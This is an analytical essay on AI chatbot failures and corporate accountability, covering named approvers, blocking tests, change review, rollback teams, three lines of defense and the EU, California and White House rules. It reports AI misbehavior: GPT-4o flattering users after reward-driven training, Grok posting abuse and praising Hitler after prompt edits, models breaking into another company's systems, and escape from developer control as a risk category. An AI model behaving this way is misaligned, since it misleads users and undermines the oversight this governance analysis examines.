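We know about these incidents because they became public, and all of them were sudden, visible and easy to mock. Grok misbehaved publicly on X. GPT-4o's earlier, milder flattery lasted longer and got much less attention. Slow or private faults are therefore probably underrepresented among known incidents, and they may have different causes.

The selection also distorts the table because faults that staff notice and fix before launch never become incidents. This makes companies' own checks look worse than they may be, since users appear to have noticed first in half or more of the incidents. OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) may describe another failure that a company caught in time. Such successes seldom become public, so there could be hundreds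 more or hardly any.

Without them, it is impossible to work out how much ownership gaps raise the risk of failure. Suppose that four of the six incidents involved a gap: Gemini's pictures, GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's July posts and the photo-editing tool. (Two of those four are only probable.) To find how much riskier a release with a gap is, divide the odds of a gap among failures by the odds of a gap among all comparable releases:

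P(failure | gap) ÷ P(failure | no gap) = [P(gap | failure) ÷ P(no gap | failure)] ÷ [P(gap) ÷ P(no gap)]

Four of the six failures had a gap, so the odds of a gap among failures are 2. If a third of all releases have a gap, the odds among all releases are 0.5, and releases with a gap fail four times as often as those without. If two thirds have one, the odds among all releases are also 2, and a gap makes no difference. If four fifths do, releases with a gap fail half as often as the others, which would be strange but is consistent with the table.

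Nobody knows how common these gaps are, but the review of 12 developers' safety frameworks suggests they may be common, at least for severe dangers. If so, finding gaps after a failure is weak evidence that they caused it.

Four of the six incidents come from xAI and X, which had the same owner throughout, so the table is closer to a comparison of three companies than of six independent cases. Anything peculiar to Musk's management appears in it four times.

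What outsiders learn about each company depends partly on who sued it and over what. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) predicted that evidence about chatbots would stay out of California lawsuits similar to New Mexico's, because the California cases were about features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. If New Mexico's case had been as narrow, the messages about a "Mark decision" might still be private.

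People also tend to give explanations that suit them. Google and OpenAI both emphasized inadequate testing, which a company can fix without blaming anyone in particular, though OpenAI also admitted to a bad decision. xAI blamed individual employees and then old code. Employees remember the warnings their managers ignored, and an attorney general seeking a large judgment blames the chief executive. Google's failure looks like poor testing and Meta's looks more like a decision from the top, but that may be partly because Meta had to hand over its employees' messages in a lawsuit, while Google has published nothing comparable about Gemini's pictures.

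## Ways of assigning responsibility for model behavior

A company can prepare for the next incident by making somebody answerable for its chatbot's behavior, even if it doesn't know exactly what caused the last one. It could do this in several ways. There is little evidence on how well these ways of assigning responsibility work at AI companies, but the incidents suggest which problems each would have caught.

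### A named approver

Before each launch, one person reads the test results and the testers' notes and signs a form accepting the model's behavior. Everyone knows in advance who she is, and the release waits until she signs.

Having a named approver would probably have helped Google most, since none of the employees Solana interviewed could name a person responsible for Gemini's pictures. The approver would still have had to think of requesting a picture of a German soldier in 1943, but she would have had a strong reason to test some awkward requests. At OpenAI, an approver might well have seen the excellent A/B results and released the flattering GPT-4o anyway. But the Model Behavior team would have known where to send its complaint, and OpenAI could have checked later whether she read it.

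*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises against splitting final responsibility for AI risks among several executives, because that can dilute it. Meta's chatbot rulebook may be an example. Staff from three departments approved it, including the passage about romantic conversations with children.

An approver can't do much about changes that nobody thinks of as a launch. The edit that made Grok talk about South Africa went live at about 3:15 a.m., and Grok's July failure began with a code update late on a Monday night. An approver also slows down the launches she does see. People will remember a bad release she approved and forget the good ones she delayed, so she has a reason to be too cautious. If her bosses overrule her often enough, she may start to approve everything.

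### Tests that can stop a launch

A test can reliably stop launches only if staff choose the pass mark before they see the new model's score. Otherwise, anyone who wants to launch can argue that a slightly bad score is good enough.

A test that could block release, using a few dozen historical requests, would very probably have caught Gemini's pictures, and a similar test for sycophancy should have caught the April update to GPT-4o. No test would have kept Grok's photo editing off X, because X's safety staff had already warned management about the harm.

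Each update should have to stay within a fixed limit on sycophancy. If it only has to be about as good as the last one, a chatbot can become more sycophantic in small steps. GPT-4o's March version was already sycophantic, so comparing the April update with it would have understated the problem.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 5% of test conversations and the ceiling is 6%. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. An update that doesn't increase flattery will still exceed the ceiling about 7% of the time. A company with ten independent tests like this one would wrongly stop about half of its harmless updates, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. Managers would soon get used to ignoring the results. With 10,000 conversations per test, the standard error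 falls to about 0.2 points and false alarms almost disappear.

Testing a model on more conversations won't reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, so testers' impressions still matter. OpenAI promised in May 2025 that such impressions could block a launch. To limit delays, a company could let testers hold a release for a week on an impression alone, which would give them time to write a test for the fault they suspect.

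### Change review and staged release

Two-person change review works best when software enforces it. If the system won't run a prompt without a second person's approval, an employee with access to the file can't skip the review. This would probably have stopped the May edit to Grok, unless the person who made it could also turn off the check. It might not have stopped the February edit, since xAI's reviewers reportedly let it through.

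The July failure required a different kind of review because the engineer had changed code rather than the prompt. A reviewer needs to compare the full text the model receives before and after the change. That comparison would have shown the old line about not being afraid to offend people as an addition, even if the code that restored it looked harmless.

After the review, the company can send the change to 1% of conversations for a few hours and expand it only if the replies look normal. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives gradually widening access as an example of a safety measure. In July, a staged release would have produced far fewer abusive replies before someone noticed. But the company has to check for the right problem. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a staged release, and the early users liked the flattering model.

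Reviews and staged releases also delay repairs. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery by changing its system prompt late on a Sunday night, which would have been harder if two people had to review the change and a trial had to be run first. A company could allow emergency edits and review them the next morning, though staff in a hurry would be tempted to label routine edits as emergencies.

### A team that can roll back

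Some faults will get past every check, so someone who can restore the previous version without asking permission should always be on duty. The July posts are the best argument for this, because Grok was already abusing Polish politicians when it was the middle of the night in California. An engineer on duty with that authority could have restored the old code hours before Grok praised Hitler.

Giving on-call staff the authority to shut a model down matters as much as having them on duty at night. Even if xAI's promised monitoring team was working that night, it may not have been able to turn the bot off. To stop the photo-editing tool, an on-call engineer would have had to disable it while Musk was boasting about Grok's place in the app rankings. Few engineers would do that without a written rule to point to, such as one requiring a shutdown whenever the tool produces sexual images of children.

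A rollback also requires a good earlier version. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it restored a model that was also sycophantic. Google had no earlier version of Gemini's image generation of people that it trusted, so it turned the feature off for six months. A company that can undo changes quickly may also be tempted to test them less before release, which would expose users to dangerous advice before the rollback.

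### Published prompts and specifications

A published system prompt lets outsiders see what a company told its chatbot to do. A published behavior specification describes how the company wants the chatbot to behave, so outsiders can compare its answers with that description. Neither document can stop a release, but both make it harder for the company to deny a fault or hide a political instruction.

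Publishing Grok's system prompt would probably have discouraged the February edit, because an employee is less likely to tell the chatbot to ignore criticism of his boss if he knows the public will read the instruction within the hour. Publication failed in July because xAI's staff updated the public copy by hand and the live bot was running on different text. The company could fix this by having the software that assembles the prompt also publish it. Publishing the prompt still wouldn't expose changes made in training, such as the reward signals that made GPT-4o flatter people. OpenAI's specification already had a rule against flattery, which at least gave critics a definite standard to hold the company to.

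If a company publishes its chatbot's instructions, people who want to manipulate the chatbot can study them. Publication could also lead companies to put embarrassing preferences into training, where outsiders can't read them.

### Where safety staff should sit

Anyone with the power to hold a launch has to report to somebody, and people disagree about who that should be.

The argument for putting safety staff inside research or product teams is that engineers make most of the important choices long before launch. Safety staff on the team can question a reward signal the week engineers add it, when it is still easy to remove, but a reviewer who first sees the finished model can do little except ask for a delay. The Next Web also notes that a central risk team's warnings can be filed away because the people who write the assessments aren't the ones closest to the models.

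The argument for independence is that a team can't easily stop the people it reports to. A tester whose manager wants to launch depends on that manager for her promotion and for passing on her warning. This matters even when nobody behaves badly. Schuett cites critics of corporate risk management who argue that risk staff can adopt the risk attitudes of the people making the profits if they work too closely with them.

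Supporters of embedding can reply that an independent team is often uninformed, because it may see only what the builders choose to show it and may not realize this. The former Google employee quoted by Fox Business described a version of this problem, in which product teams could refuse reviewers' requests for tests. A separate team can also be easy to abolish. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in 2023, the team had its own leaders and a promise of 20% of the company's computing power, according to TNW. It was gone by the following May. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

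Some recent evidence also supports embedding safety staff in research. OpenAI moved its safety teams into research in July 2026. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions suggest that safety staff inside research can sometimes prevail.

Supporters of independence can answer that these were easy cases. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, regulators were watching, and GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores were bad. A friendlier, slightly sycophantic model with excellent usage figures would be a harder test of whether an embedded team can say no. The Next Web also objects that OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. When one named team was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, outsiders at least knew whom to ask.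 OpenAI has partly answered this objection by saying its research leaders for those risks all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Much of this dispute disappears if the two sides are describing different jobs. Finding a fault early requires someone close to the work, while stopping a release requires someone whose career doesn't depend on shipping it. A company could give these jobs to different people.

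### Three lines of defense

Risk managers in banking and other industries have a standard way of dividing the work, called the three lines of defense. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how AI companies could use it:

1. The managers who run research and products are the first line. They own the risks their work creates.
2. Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They help the first line with expertise, but also monitor and challenge it.
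3. Internal auditors are the third line. They check the work of both other lines and report to the board of directors, independently of management.

Suppose a company with this structure is preparing an update that makes its chatbot flatter people. The head of product owns the risk. Behavior specialists work beside the engineers and try out each candidate model. One specialist writes a note saying that the new model praises everything. A risk officer outside the product team asks whether a test for flattery exists and who has answered the note. Later, an auditor picks ten past launches and compares what the testers wrote with what the approvers read. If warnings repeatedly fail to reach the approvers, someone who doesn't work for the head of product tells the board.

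Schuett argues that the model would help find gaps in risk coverage. A gap can arise because nobody is responsible for a risk, because two teams each think the other is, or because the responsible person lacks the time or skill to deal with it. Auditors can also find safety practices that look good on paper but don't work, which Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the model.

But the second line has no veto in this model. In Schuett's version, a legal team belongs to the second line only if it supports the first and has no power to decide. The head of product in the example could read the risk officer's objection and launch anyway, much as OpenAI did in April 2025. On paper, no ownership gap would exist, because the first line has both the duty and the authority, but the owner would be the person with the most to gain from launching. To protect against this, the company would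 have to add a rule that the risk officer can hold a launch until a more senior executive lifts the hold in writing.

Skills are also a problem. Schuett thinks companies should generally extend their existing risk teams and arguably shouldn't give second-line duties to technical safety or ethics teams, which rarely see risk management as their job. That may be sensible for lawsuits or weapons, but for flattery it could leave someone who knows little about chatbots challenging the people who build them. Critics already complain that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line.

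Other critics find the model slow and expensive, or worry that it makes everyone feel safer than they are. Schuett quotes one summary of the last complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He replies that these shortcomings are real but don't discredit the model as a whole.

Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines of defense model reduces risk, although 75% of the 14,518 internal auditors surveyed in 2015 said their organization used it. The closest evidence is a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, which covered only internal audit. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that weren't audited, but the sample was small and the result reflects only managers' perceptions. The model became more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but that may only be because regulators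 wanted something to recommend. Schuett wrote in 2022 that neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI labs seemed to have adopted it.

### What outside rules require

The European Commission's code comes closest to making AI companies use the three lines. Its standard arrangement separates the monitoring of severe risks from research and product development. Someone with Mia Glaese's title at OpenAI, vice president of research and safety, apparently couldn't do that monitoring, though OpenAI may have assigned it to someone else. The code also commits companies to giving the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

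Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the same overview, the Commission could start demanding information or ordering recalls on August 2, 2026.

Every company that follows the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also consider whether its model poses other risks. The code's examples include harm to public mental health, discrimination, false content and intimate images made without consent. Flattery could therefore fall under the code if it harms many people's mental health. But a risk counts only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a company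 could reasonably object that much weaker chatbots can also flatter people.

Political slant is also a borderline case. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A secret instruction to favor one party might qualify, but a chatbot that leans left or right because of its training data probably wouldn't.

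The code covers ordinary model behavior more clearly once that behavior has caused serious harm. A company has 10 days to notify the authorities after learning that its model led to someone's death, and 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental health. Companies must also give the EU's AI Office their system prompt and a specification of how the model should behave, but they don't have to publish either in full. If a company deliberately makes a change that undermines its reasons for considering the severe risks acceptable, it must reassess those risks before releasing the change. Making a model's tone warmer would seldom require this unless the company already treated flattery as one of those risks.

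California's SB 53 leaves companies much freer to decide who does what, since it doesn't require a named approver or a separate safety team. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin (2025), a law firm. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and describe their "internal governance practices" for making sure staff carry it out. They must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model.

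SB 53 doesn't cover flattery or political slant. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A flattering chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations wouldn't meet this definition. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and questions whether disclosure is adequate even for catastrophic risk.

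The newest rules are promises that six companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. This arrangement is close to the three lines of defense, and the accord covers every company in the incidents described here.

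*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

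The accord mostly concerns severe risks. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its commitment to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to prevent unintended hacking. A company could read "areas like" to include flattery or political slant, but it could also keep every promise without testing for either. The companies also agreed to "empower" the internal team to make sure problems get fixed, which may or may not include the power to hold back a release.

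The auditors will have trouble assessing ordinary behavior even if a company asks them to. Schuett warns that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and that an audit usually covers a single point in time. An auditor could check whether xAI's software now enforces review of changes, but would probably miss a prompt edit that lasted only a few hours.
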